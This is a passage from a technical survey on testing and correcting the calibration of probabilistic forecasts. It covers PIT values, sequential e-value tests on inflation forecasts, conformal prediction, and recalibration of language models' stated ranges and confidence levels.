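A test that uses several averages needs a matrix of long-run variances and covariances instead of a single variance. The average of y² checks the width of the forecasts, and the averages of higher powers check their asymmetry and tails. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 forecasts, Knüppel found that the test had good error rates and power when applied to the rescaled PIT values. He recommends using fewer powers in small samples, and perhaps only the first. The long-run variance must be estimated from the same record, so short records with strong dependence remain difficult.

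In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) define a stricter condition than a uniform PIT histogram. A forecast is cross-calibrated if its PIT value is uniform whatever the competing forecasters predicted and whatever happened earlier. One of their tests uses regression to check whether the competitors' forecasts help predict whether the PIT value falls below a given level. In a simulation with 50 cases, the test rejected a climatological forecaster 99.7% of the time when it used the forecasts of a better-informed expert. Without the expert's forecasts, it rejected 5.1% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, because the climatological forecaster's PIT values are uniform.

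These tests allow for outcomes that depend on one another over time, but only for forecasts one step ahead. For ideal forecasts q steps ahead, Strähl and Ziegel show only that PIT values taken q steps apart are independent of one another. They applied the tests to the Bank of England's forecasts for the next quarter. On 45 quarters of consumer price inflation, the tests rejected calibration because the forecasts were wrong at probability levels between 0.13 and 0.26.

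Weather services often issue ensembles, which are sets of possible outcomes from repeated runs of a model. The rank of the actual outcome among the ensemble members replaces the PIT value, and a reliable ensemble has a flat histogram of ranks. Bröcker and Bouallègue (2020), in *Stratified rank histograms for ensemble forecast verification under serial dependence*, developed tests for ranks that are dependent over time. The tests need few further assumptions because they use information about the correlations between cases that the probabilistic forecasts already contain. Bröcker makes this point in general terms in *Statistical evaluation of probabilistic forecasts in weather and climate*.

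### A bet against uniform PIT values

Standard tests also assume that the analyst chose the evaluation period in advance, which people who monitor forecasts rarely do. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. A p-value calculated at that point is invalid, because the data determined when the test took place. If the forecaster waits, the bias may reverse and leave a flat histogram over the full year. Running a standard 5% test of an average ten times, at equal intervals as the data accumulate, raises the rate of false alarms to about 19%.

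Arnold and colleagues solve this problem with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. An e-value is easiest to understand as the payoff from a bet against the hypothesis.

A bettor starts with 1 unit of capital and bets that the PIT values are not uniform. Before each outcome, the bettor chooses a probability density b on the range from 0 to 1. The capital is then multiplied by b(u), where u is the outcome's PIT value. If u is uniform, the expected multiplier is the area under b, which is 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. If PIT values tend to fall where b is high, the capital grows.

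Arnold and colleagues mainly use beta densities,

b(u) = uᵃ⁻¹(1 − u)ᶜ⁻¹ / B(a, c),

where B(a, c) is the constant that makes the area 1. They estimate a and c from all earlier PIT values and update them after every outcome. For the first ten outcomes they set the multiplier to 1, because there are too few data to estimate the parameters well. Suppose the forecasts have been too narrow and the estimates are a = c = 0.5, which gives a U-shaped density. A PIT value of 0.02 then multiplies the capital by 2.27, while a value of 0.5 reduces it to 0.64 of what it was.

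For forecasts one step ahead, the capital after n outcomes is the product of n multipliers. If the forecasts are calibrated, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. No stopping rule can raise the expected capital in a fair game above its starting value of 1, so if the bettor stops on first reaching 100, the chance of stopping with 100 is at most 1 in 100. An analyst can therefore check the capital after every outcome and reject calibration at the 1% level as soon as it reaches 100.

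The logarithm of the capital is also the total log score that a forecaster would have gained by applying the fitted Beta map to every forecast and refitting it each time. This is because a recalibration map with density b changes the log score by log b(u).

### Bets on overlapping forecasts

The simple product fails for forecasts several months ahead. With 12-month forecasts, the bettor would know the latest outcomes when choosing the density for the next PIT value. Those outcomes share most of their shocks with the next outcome, so even an ideal forecaster's next PIT value would be partly predictable, and the bet would be unfair.

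Arnold and colleagues therefore split the record into h separate games. For forecasts three months ahead, the first game uses months 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts at month 2, and the third starts at month 3. They track capital and estimate a beta density separately for each game. Forecasts within a game don't overlap, so each game is fair, and the average capital over the h games is an e-value at any time fixed in advance.

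An analyst who watches the average continuously could still gain an unfair advantage. Each game is fair given what the bettor knew when placing the bet, but data from the months between the bet and the result help predict that result, and the analyst could use them to decide when to stop. Ville's inequality therefore applies to each game separately but not to the average.

To correct for this, Arnold and colleagues record the highest capital that each game has reached, average these highs and require the result to exceed

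e × log(h) / α,

where e is 2.718. At the 1% level, the threshold is 299 for forecasts three months ahead, 487 for six months and 675 for 12 months, compared with 100 for one month. The data also become thinner. A record of 460 forecasts gives each of 12 games only about 38 outcomes, so the test loses power at long horizons.

### Inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland

*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) applied the test to monthly forecasts of annual consumer price inflation 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Grob and colleagues fitted each model to the first 40% of a region's data and re-estimated it every month afterwards. This gave 470 one-month forecasts for the United States, 305 for Switzerland and 175 for the euro area, all ending in April 2025.

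They compared nine models. Three simple ones use past inflation as the forecast, taking either the latest rate, the average of the last 20 months or the whole set of the last 20 values. A fourth, an autoregression, predicts the next change in inflation from the latest one. Three Bayesian vector autoregressions predict about 20 economic series together and differ only in their prior assumptions. The last two are a dynamic factor model, which summarises many series with a few common factors, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

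For some of the one-month-ahead forecasts, the table compares KS tests of the full record with the highest e-value reached. The vector autoregressions shown use the Minnesota prior, which pulls their coefficients towards a simple pattern.

| Region | Model | KS p-value | Highest e-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.381 | 1.91 × 10²² |
| United States | Autoregression | 0.260 | 1.82 × 10⁴ |
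| Euro area | Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.205 | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ |
| Euro area | Dynamic factor model | 0.815 | 1.90 × 10⁷ |
| Switzerland | Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.871 | 203 |
| Switzerland | Autoregression | 0.109 | 1.42 |

The KS test rejects none of the six models, but the e-values reject all of them except the Swiss autoregression. Overlapping forecast periods can't explain the difference, because these are one-month forecasts.

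Most of the evidence against the calibration of the American vector autoregression comes from the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when its forecasts were far too narrow. The KS test probably missed this because it is insensitive to extreme values. A single PIT value of 0.000001 changes the empirical distribution of 470 values by at most 0.002, but it multiplies the capital of a bettor using a beta density with a = c = 0.7 by 33. The peak capital of 1.91 × 10²² corresponds to a total log-score gain of 51, or at least 0.11 per month up to that point. That is more than three times the gain per forecast from Wu and Griffin's static Beta map on US inflation.

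The dynamic factor model's forecasts for the euro area show the benefit of continuous monitoring. Their e-value stayed near 1 for most of the record, then began to rise sharply in late 2022 and reached about 10⁷. The fitted densities of the PIT values for 2022 and 2023 were U-shaped, so the forecasts had become too narrow. A forecaster monitoring the e-value could have reacted, whereas the KS test of the whole record showed nothing unusual.

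But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of monitoring. Grob and colleagues used only one conventional test, the KS test, and a test that gives more weight to the tails might also have rejected the vector autoregressions. Some of the advantage probably comes from the beta densities, which put more weight on the extremes when past forecasts have been too narrow.

The e-value test can also mislead, because a falling e-value may mean that the error has changed direction rather than gone away. The American dynamic factor model's forecasts were too wide in the 1990s, and its e-value rose to nearly 10⁵. In the early 2000s the forecasts became too narrow, but the e-value fell because the bettor was still betting that they were too wide.

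The test failed even more clearly on the model that uses the last 20 inflation rates as its forecast. In the euro area, 46% of outcomes one month ahead fell at the extreme ranks, when about 10% would have if the forecasts were calibrated. Yet the e-value never rose above 1, possibly because inflation stayed above or below its recent range for long periods, so the bettor learned to expect one kind of error and then lost money when the other kind began.

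At longer horizons, the KS test is unreliable in the opposite direction. For 12-month American forecasts that predict the latest inflation rate, its p-value was 0.003, while the e-value peaked at 40, below the threshold for rejection. The p-value is weak evidence of miscalibration, because in the random-walk example even ideal forecasts would produce a gap large enough to give that p-value at the midpoint alone more than a fifth of the time. Failing to reach the e-value threshold is not strong evidence of calibration either, since splitting the record into 12 games leaves the test with little power.

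The e-value test still detects very bad forecasts at 12 months. The e-values were above 10³¹ for all three American vector autoregressions and above 10⁵² for the euro-area ones. Grob and colleagues excluded the worst errors, whose PIT values were exactly 0 or 1 after rounding, because they would make the multipliers zero or infinite. About 9% of the PIT values for the euro-area models were of this kind.

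### What the test needs from language-model answers

To run this test on a stream of language-model answers, an analyst would need the dates when the model gave each answer and when the outcome became known, but most benchmark files contain neither. The simple product works if each outcome arrives before the next answer. If outcomes arrive up to h answers later, the analyst needs h separate games and must choose h before looking at the results.

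The test also allows for dependence only between forecasts less than h steps apart. Dependence over longer gaps counts as miscalibration if it makes later PIT values predictable. For one-step forecasts, the null hypothesis is that each PIT value is uniform given all the earlier ones, so a model could fail even if its histogram would eventually become flat.

Questions that share a passage need separate treatment, because multiplying bets on related answers can produce large e-values by chance. Suppose ten questions always have identical PIT values, and the bettor uses the density 2u for each. The expected multiplier for one question is 1, but the expected product for all ten is 2¹⁰/11, or about 93. The analyst can avoid this by choosing the densities before seeing any of the ten results, averaging the ten multipliers and multiplying the capital by that average. This works however strongly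 the answers are correlated because, as Arnold and colleagues note, an average of e-values is always an e-value.

The test also requires a PIT value for every answer, but models often state only a range or a few quantiles. Arnold and colleagues provide a version for such forecasts that uses upper and lower bounds on the PIT value. Its power depends on how close together the quantiles are.

Another problem arises when a model gives an answer a probability of 100% and the answer is wrong. The randomised PIT value is then exactly 0. Arnold and colleagues' software ignores values of exactly 0 or 1, so it would discard the most serious errors a model can make. An analyst should count these errors separately, since a calibrated model would never make one.

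If the test rejects calibration, the fitted beta density could serve as a recalibration map, but a high e-value shows only that the map would have improved past forecasts. When the American dynamic factor model's errors changed direction in the early 2000s, applying this map would have made the forecasts worse until the map adapted to the change.

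## Numerical ranges stated by language models

When a language model forecasts a numerical quantity, the PIT applies much as it does to inflation. However, the PIT needs a full distribution, and models seldom give one. A model forecasting the silver market's supply deficit might give a range of 90 to 140 million ounces with 90% confidence, which leaves most of the distribution unstated.

### What a stated range reveals of the PIT

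Suppose a 90% range runs from the model's 5th percentile to its 95th. An outcome below the range has a PIT value under 0.05, an outcome inside it has a value between 0.05 and 0.95, and an outcome above it has a value over 0.95. The range does not determine the PIT value more precisely than this. If the model is calibrated, 5% of outcomes fall below its ranges, 90% inside and 5% above.

Studies of language models usually report only coverage, the share of outcomes inside the range, which doesn't show how many outcomes fall below the range and how many above. Ranges with 70% coverage may miss 15% of outcomes on each side because they are too narrow, or 2% below and 28% above because they are too low. Widening the ranges corrects the first fault, but the second mainly requires shifting them upward.

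The ranges that language models state are probably both too narrow and off-center. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, estimated 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs. Their 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. On percentages from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%, so when a range missed the true value there, it was probably often too low.

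### More quantiles, repeated samples and token probabilities

Five quantiles divide the PIT into six bins instead of three. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used five quantiles to study forecasts of measles cases in US states between 1928 and 1962. Outcomes should exceed a calibrated 75th percentile 25% of the time. In forecasts 20 weeks ahead, they exceeded the models' stated 75th percentile 82.3% of the time on average over 28 models, so the upper quantiles were usually far too low.

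*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) examined the size of errors in measles forecasts and found a different problem. The more capable models lost most accuracy at the 90th percentile, which they set far too high because they extrapolated the early growth of outbreaks that then stayed small. Both findings can be true, because the upper quantiles can be slightly too low in most seasons and enormously too high in a few. A PIT histogram would show the first error clearly but could miss the second, because it records how often outcomes fall in each bin and not how far they are from the forecast.

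*OpenEstimate* (2025) elicits complete distributions, so an analyst can calculate an exact PIT value for every answer.

Running the same prompt many times also gives a distribution. With 99 sampled answers, the true value can take 100 positions among them, and its rank serves as a PIT value, as it does for weather ensembles. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained a small network to predict seven quantiles of the samples from the internal activations of Llama-2-7B, an older open model. On synthetic series, the network's 90% ranges contained about 91% of the model's samples. This figure measures agreement with the model's samples rather than with true values, so ranges that matched the model's distribution perfectly would still be too narrow if the model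 were overconfident.

Token probabilities can give a distribution from a single run if the answer is short. For a small whole number, the probabilities of the possible first tokens are almost the distribution itself. Longer numbers are harder. Llama-2, for example, writes each digit as a separate token, so a number's order of magnitude may not be known until its last digit.

Whole-number answers also need the randomised PIT, which Resin and colleagues define as

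Z = F(y−) + U × (F(y) − F(y−)),

where F(y−) is the forecast probability of a value below y, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. If a model gives 20% to values below 4 and 50% to 4 itself, and the answer is 4, Z is a random draw between 0.2 and 0.7.

### FermiEval: coverage that hardly rises with the stated level

Epstein and colleagues built FermiEval from 1,000 estimation questions set for Science Olympiad, a school competition. One example is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models gave both ends of their ranges as whole powers of ten. Epstein and colleagues used 500 questions to fit corrections and the other 500 to test them. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap by 2025 standards.

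On average, the 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made little difference to coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges, each with a standard error of about 2 points. These shortfalls are more serious because the ranges were rounded to whole powers of ten. A calibrated model would often have to round its ranges outwards, so it would cover more than the stated share.

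Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model sees only part of its own distribution each time it answers, as if through a tunnel. If the visible part holds a share β of the probability, a 99% range covers at most 0.99β. With β = 0.65, the theory predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, roughly as observed. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any explanation of why coverage barely changes with the stated confidence level would fit these numbers.

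The theory also implies a remedy. If the visible part changes at random between runs, an analyst can ask the same question many times and take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that this recovers the ends of the model's full 90% range, but they report no experiments on it. The model's full distribution could also be miscalibrated.

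### QuantSightBench: forecasts of quantities in the news

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven larger models on 1,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 older articles before giving a lower end, a median and an upper end for each forecast.

None of the models reached 90% coverage with its 90% ranges. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, at 61.5%. In a separate comparison of 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, three models widened their ranges when asked for higher confidence, but by too little, so their coverage fell further short at higher stated levels.

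Coverage also fell as the true answers got larger. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but under 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half of those. Grouping questions by the true answer probably exaggerates this pattern, because the largest answers include many that turned out surprisingly large. Grouping by the model's median would avoid the problem.

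If the pattern holds after that check, a single recalibration map would make ranges too wide for small numbers and too narrow for large ones. The analyst could instead fit separate maps for small and large medians, since the median is known before the outcome. Separating forecasts by the number of searches might also help. Coverage fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times, probably because models searched more on harder questions.

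### Results on newer models

ForecastBench-Sim tests some of the strongest models of autumn 2026, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues ran simulated worlds partway, gave the models a written report and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world 1,000 times with different random events. In the strategy game FreeCiv, the ranges between the models' stated 5th and 95th percentiles contained 22% to 77% of the replayed values, rather than the intended 90%.

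Lee and colleagues warn that ranges can miss the true value by being in the wrong place, not just by being too narrow. The models were also given only part of the simulator's state, and most ran at their lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning might help, but the evidence is mixed. In QuantSightBench, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but slightly lowered GPT-5.1's, and *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* found no consistent effect of effort on coverage.

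It is also unclear whether more capable models make better or worse numerical forecasts. Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models made worse long-range forecasts in FreeCiv. In a later study, with newer models and 1,000 replays of each game, more capable models did better at every range, so the earlier result may not apply to current systems. Even the best of the newer models, however, forecast FreeCiv less accurately than a simple rule based on average changes in the other games.

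### Could dependence explain the shortfall?

The coverage of the best model in QuantSightBench was 10.9 points below its target. If the 1,000 questions were independent, the standard error of that coverage would be 1.3 points. But news questions can share events. If we assume a design effect of 4, which is not estimated from the data, the questions are equivalent to 250 independent ones, the standard error doubles to 2.6 points, and the gap is still about four standard errors.

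The design effect would have to be about 18 to reduce the gap to two standard errors. With a correlation of 0.3 within groups, each group would need nearly 60 related questions to produce that effect. The gap is also a conservative choice because it comes from the best of eleven models.

A design effect doesn't account for an influence common to all the questions. Every outcome in QuantSightBench became known within the same five months, so an unusually surprising period would have lowered coverage for every model. FermiEval avoids this problem because its questions are about stable facts. Coverage of GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges there was 35 percentage points too low, which would be about eight standard errors even with a design effect of 4.

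The FreeCiv results are less certain because they come from only eight games. In the extreme case where each game counts as one observation, a calibrated model's coverage would have a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could explain 77% coverage but not 22%. The measles data contain 1,339 combinations of state and season, but only 35 seasons. Even if each season counted as one observation, the 82.3% exceedance rate would be nearly eight standard errors above 25%.

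Dependence is therefore very unlikely to explain the overconfidence. It matters more for the correction.

### Split conformal prediction

The version of split conformal prediction that Epstein and colleagues used has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a range from L to U on each of n calibration questions with known answers y.
2. Give each question the score s = max(L − y, y − U), which is the distance from the answer to the range, or a negative number if the answer is inside.
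3. Sort the scores and call the k-th smallest q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the acceptable miss rate.
4. For a new question, replace the model's range with one from L − q to U + q.

With 500 calibration questions and 90% ranges, q is the 451st smallest score.

The new answer lies inside the corrected range exactly when its score is at most q. If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The probability that its rank is at most k is then k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Exchangeability is needed only to make the rank uniform, and the result holds whatever ranges the model originally stated. The rank divided by n + 1 is in effect the new score's PIT value relative to the old scores.

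The correction brought coverage close to the stated level for every main model in FermiEval. Epstein and colleagues also tried ranges built from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. They took the 20 most likely first tokens, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and added exponents to the range, most likely first, until their total probability passed the stated level. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results, where lower interval scores are better.

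| Stated level | Coverage, stated ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated ranges | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Using token probabilities raised coverage without any calibration data, but made the score worse at the 90% level. The conformal correction gave the best (lowest) score at every level. Averaged over the three models, it reduced the score by 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges.

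The corrected 99% ranges may still be of little use. A miss adds a penalty of 200 points to the score for each power of ten between the answer and the range. If the corrected ranges were 20 powers of ten wide on average and missed 1% of answers, the missed answers would have to lie about 45 powers of ten outside them to produce a score of 109. So either the ranges are extremely wide or a few answers are still very far outside them.

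### Conformal corrections and PIT maps

A PIT map can correct every confidence level at once and treat the lower and upper sides differently, but it needs a distribution. Since GPT-4o-mini's 99% ranges covered only 64% of answers, a true 90% range must usually extend beyond anything the model stated. A PIT map can't show how far, because it only changes the probabilities assigned to the stated endpoints. Conformal prediction measures how far the answers fall from those endpoints, so it can show how much to widen the range.

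The two methods are nearly the same if the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* divides the distance from the model's estimate to the answer by the width of the model's stated range. If the distribution is normal and centred on the estimate, this score depends only on how far the PIT value is from 1/2. Choosing a quantile of the scores is then the same as fitting a symmetric PIT map at a single level. The correction is symmetric, so it widens both sides of the range even when almost all the misses are above it, as they may have been on the health survey.

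This correction brought coverage near 95% for most groups of questions, typically with a multiplier between 2 and 5. The paper describes this as expanding the ranges two to five times, but its formula extends the range on each side of the estimate by the multiplier times the full original width, so the new range is four to ten times as wide as the original.

The calibration sets were also small, with at most 30 answers for each combination of model, dataset and effort setting. With 30 answers, the 95% correction equals the largest score, so one bad answer could determine the width of every corrected range in its group. The paper recommends at least 15 answers, but a finite range with a 95% guarantee needs at least 19.

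*LEAP* (2026) takes an estimate from the model but sets the spread from a fixed table, according to the kind of evidence behind the estimate, instead of using the model's stated uncertainty. This prevents an overconfident model from choosing narrow ranges, but it may discard useful information, since every model in QuantSightBench tended to give wider ranges when its errors were larger. *LEAP* also discards estimates more than four standard deviations from a prior based on data, since these usually come from mistakes such as mixed-up units. A similar filter could stop a few such mistakes from determining a 99% conformal correction, as long as it also applied to new answers.

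### What dependence does to the correction

Suppose the 500 calibration questions consist of 125 groups of four, and the four questions in each group always have identical scores, which gives a design effect of 4. The 451st smallest score then belongs to the 113th of the 125 groups, ranked by score. A question from a new group therefore falls inside the corrected range with probability 113/126, or 89.7%, so average coverage is almost unchanged.

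But 89.7% is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn, and only one was drawn. If the questions were independent, the true coverage of the corrected ranges would have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points across calibration sets. With the groups of four, it is 2.7 points, so a set of 90% ranges could easily have a true coverage of 87% or 93%.

The problem is worse at higher confidence levels. For 99% ranges, q is the 496th smallest score, which belongs to the 124th group. The average miss rate rises from 1% to 2/126, or about 1.6%. The correction also depends on only the two worst groups. A PIT map has the same weakness in its tails.

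Randomly splitting questions into calibration and test sets can hide the problem of dependent errors, as it can for a recalibration map. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* generated questions by combining countries, personality traits and thresholds, so related questions may have been in both sets. Drift causes a different problem, because a correction fitted to small quantities would probably leave the ranges too narrow if later questions concerned large ones.

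### Adaptive conformal inference for sequences

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adapted the method to sequences whose behaviour may change. They replace the fixed miss rate α with a working value αₜ and update it after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and widens the next range, while a hit raises αₜ by 0.0005 and narrows it. One miss therefore cancels nine hits.

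The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over T outcomes gives

αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(Tα − number of misses), with t = T.

The working value can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the method issues an unbounded range, which can't miss, so the value rises again. A similar argument limits it from above. The number of misses must therefore stay near Tα, and the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

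(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ = 0.005. Coverage over two-year windows stayed close to 90%. With a fixed α, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

The guarantee is weak for records as short as most language-model benchmarks. With α₁ = 0.1, γ = 0.005 and 1,000 questions, it allows the miss rate to differ from 10% by up to 18.1 points. A miss rate of 28% would satisfy it, which is worse than the 20.9% miss rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's uncorrected ranges in QuantSightBench. Raising γ to 0.05 reduces the margin to 1.9 points, but three misses in a row then take αₜ from 0.1 to below 0, which makes the next range unbounded.

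*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it covers only the average over the stream. A method that repeatedly gave nine unbounded ranges and then an empty one would have exactly 90% coverage but no practical value. The guarantee also allows misses to cluster. With γ = 0.005, if half the answers suddenly started falling outside the ranges, αₜ would take at least 45 questions to drop from 0.10 to 0.01, and the ranges could stay too narrow for much of that time.

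## Yes-or-no correctness: confidence in a single answer

Most of the confidence that language models state is in a single answer, which is either right or wrong. A stated confidence of 0.9 specifies the whole forecast distribution, whereas a numerical range leaves the tails unstated. However, the distribution function jumps, so the ordinary PIT is not uniform even when the forecasts are perfect.

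### The randomised PIT for right and wrong answers

A wrong answer counts as 0 and a right answer as 1. If the model states confidence p, the distribution function rises from 0 to 1 − p at the wrong answer and from 1 − p to 1 at the right answer. The ordinary PIT value is therefore 1 − p for every wrong answer and 1 for every right one. A calibrated model that always stated 0.9 would have 90% of its PIT values at 1.

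For an answer with stated confidence p, the randomised PIT draws a value uniformly from the outcome's jump in the predictive CDF, which is (0, 1 − p) for a wrong answer and (1 − p, 1) for a right one. At a confidence of 0.9, wrong answers fall in the lowest tenth of the scale and right answers in the rest. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the values are uniform, but if 30% are wrong, 30% of the values fall in the lowest tenth.

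When a model is overconfident in its answers, the PIT values pile up on the left of the histogram, because an answer can miss in only one way. Numerical forecasts that are too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram instead, because outcomes can miss on either side.

### Why a flat histogram means more with two outcomes

Pooled PIT values for numerical outcomes can look uniform even when every forecast is wrong, as in Hamill's example of the three students. When the outcome has only two values, however, Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) prove in *Combining predictive distributions* that the randomised PIT is uniform if and only if the forecasts are auto-calibrated, meaning that a fraction p of the answers given with confidence p are correct.

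The proof looks at where the density of the PIT values changes. Let q be the share of right answers among those with confidence p. The density of their PIT values is

(1 − q)/(1 − p) below 1 − p, and q/p above it.

If q = p at every confidence level, both densities are 1 and the pooled values are uniform. For the other direction, note that the density steps up at 1 − p by

q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(p(1 − p)).

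Suppose the model uses a finite number of confidence levels. Each level has its only step at its own point 1 − p, where no other level has one, so the steps can't cancel. A uniform density has no steps, which means that q = p at every level. Gneiting and Ranjan extend this to a continuous range of levels by showing that the steps must add up to zero over every interval of confidence, however short. (A wrong answer with a confidence of 1 has a PIT value of exactly 0, so uniformity also rules out any noticeable share of those.)

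With three outcomes the steps can cancel. Gneiting and Ranjan give an example with two equally common forecasts:

| Forecast probabilities of outcomes 0, 1 and 2 | Actual frequencies | PIT density below 1/2 | PIT density above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 3/8, 3/8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The average density is 1 everywhere, even though both forecasts are wrong. Their errors can cancel because both distribution functions take the value 1/2. With only two outcomes, two forecasts that shared such a value would be identical.

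This matters for multiple-choice questions, whose options have no natural order. If the three outcomes above are options A, B and C, swapping A and B makes the pooled density 0.5 between 0.25 and 0.5, and 1.5 above 0.75, so the same forecasts fail the check. Checking only whether the chosen option is right avoids this dependence on order, but it discards information about the other options. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a forecast gives 40% to one option and 30% to each of two others. The first option is right 40% of the time, but the second is right 50% of the time, so the model's confidence in its choice is calibrated even though another option is more likely to be right.

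### Why the PIT map does not carry over

The theorem makes the randomised PIT a sound check, but it doesn't make the PIT map a sound correction. For numerical outcomes, the best map is the distribution function of the PIT, Π. Applied to a right-or-wrong answer, it changes the probability of an error from 1 − p to Π(1 − p), so the new confidence is

1 − Π(1 − p).

Suppose a model states 0.9 confidence in half its answers and is right on 70% of them. It states 0.6 confidence in the other half and is right on 60%, so only the 0.9 confidence needs correcting.

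| Answers | PIT density below 0.1 | PIT density above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated 0.9, right 70% | 0.3/0.1 = 3 | 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 |
| Stated 0.6, right 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 2 | 0.89 |

The last row gives Π(0.1) = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and Π(0.4) = 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.89 = 0.47. The map therefore turns 0.9 into 0.80 and 0.6 into 0.53. It removes only half the error in the first group and introduces an error in the second, which was already calibrated.

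The map should triple the error probability of the 0.9 answers, but it only doubles it because the histogram pools them with answers that need no correction. The pooling also makes the map raise the error probability of answers given with a confidence of 0.6, since a wrong one can have a PIT value anywhere below 0.4, including the range below 0.1 where the excess lies.

The correction still helps overall. It reduces miscalibration's contribution to the average Brier score from 0.020 to 0.007. The ECE improves proportionally less, from 0.10 to 0.083. A second pass, with a new histogram and a new map, gives 0.76 and 0.53, so repeating the correction only slowly reaches values that the analyst could have read directly from the record.

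With numerical outcomes, one pass flattens the histogram because each case's corrected PIT value is Π applied to the old one. With right-or-wrong answers, the correction moves the jump, and the analyst has to draw a new value uniformly at random within it. The new values are therefore no longer Π applied to the old ones and are not guaranteed to be uniform.

### Maps fitted to how often answers are right

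The direct approach is to estimate q, the share of right answers, as a function of the stated confidence. Four methods are standard:

- Histogram binning sorts past answers by confidence, divides them into bins and replaces each confidence with the share of right answers in its bin.
- Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases. Wherever a higher confidence level has a lower share of right answers than the level below it, the method merges the two. Equally common levels with shares of 60%, 75% and 65% become 60%, 70% and 70%.
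- Platt scaling converts the confidence c to its log-odds, log(c/(1 − c)), multiplies by a slope a, adds a constant b and converts the result back to a probability.
- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, the temperature. It is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) also applies beta calibration, which likewise fits a curve to right and wrong answers. Beta calibration is different from the Beta map that Wu and Griffin fitted to PIT values.

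With enough data, the methods give these results in the invented example:

| Method | Stated 0.9, right 70% | Stated 0.6, right 60% |
|---|---|---|
| PIT map | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2.44 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.25, b = 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Isotonic regression or binning | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The temperature here is the one with the best log score. Temperature scaling nearly corrects the first group but makes the second worse, because one parameter can't fit both. Platt scaling fits this example perfectly only because two parameters can always match two points. With more confidence levels, it would usually leave some error, whereas binning and isotonic regression could follow any increasing pattern, given enough answers at each level.

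Temperature scaling also can't move a confidence across one half, as Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. A confidence above 0.5 has positive log-odds, and dividing them by any temperature keeps them positive. So if a model always states more than 0.5 but is right less than half the time, its ECE after scaling must still exceed 0.5 minus its accuracy.

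Small models often behave this way. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, correctly answered 22.4% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set designed to invite common misconceptions. Temperature scaling could not reduce its ECE below 0.276, and the best temperature left it at 0.283. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.060.

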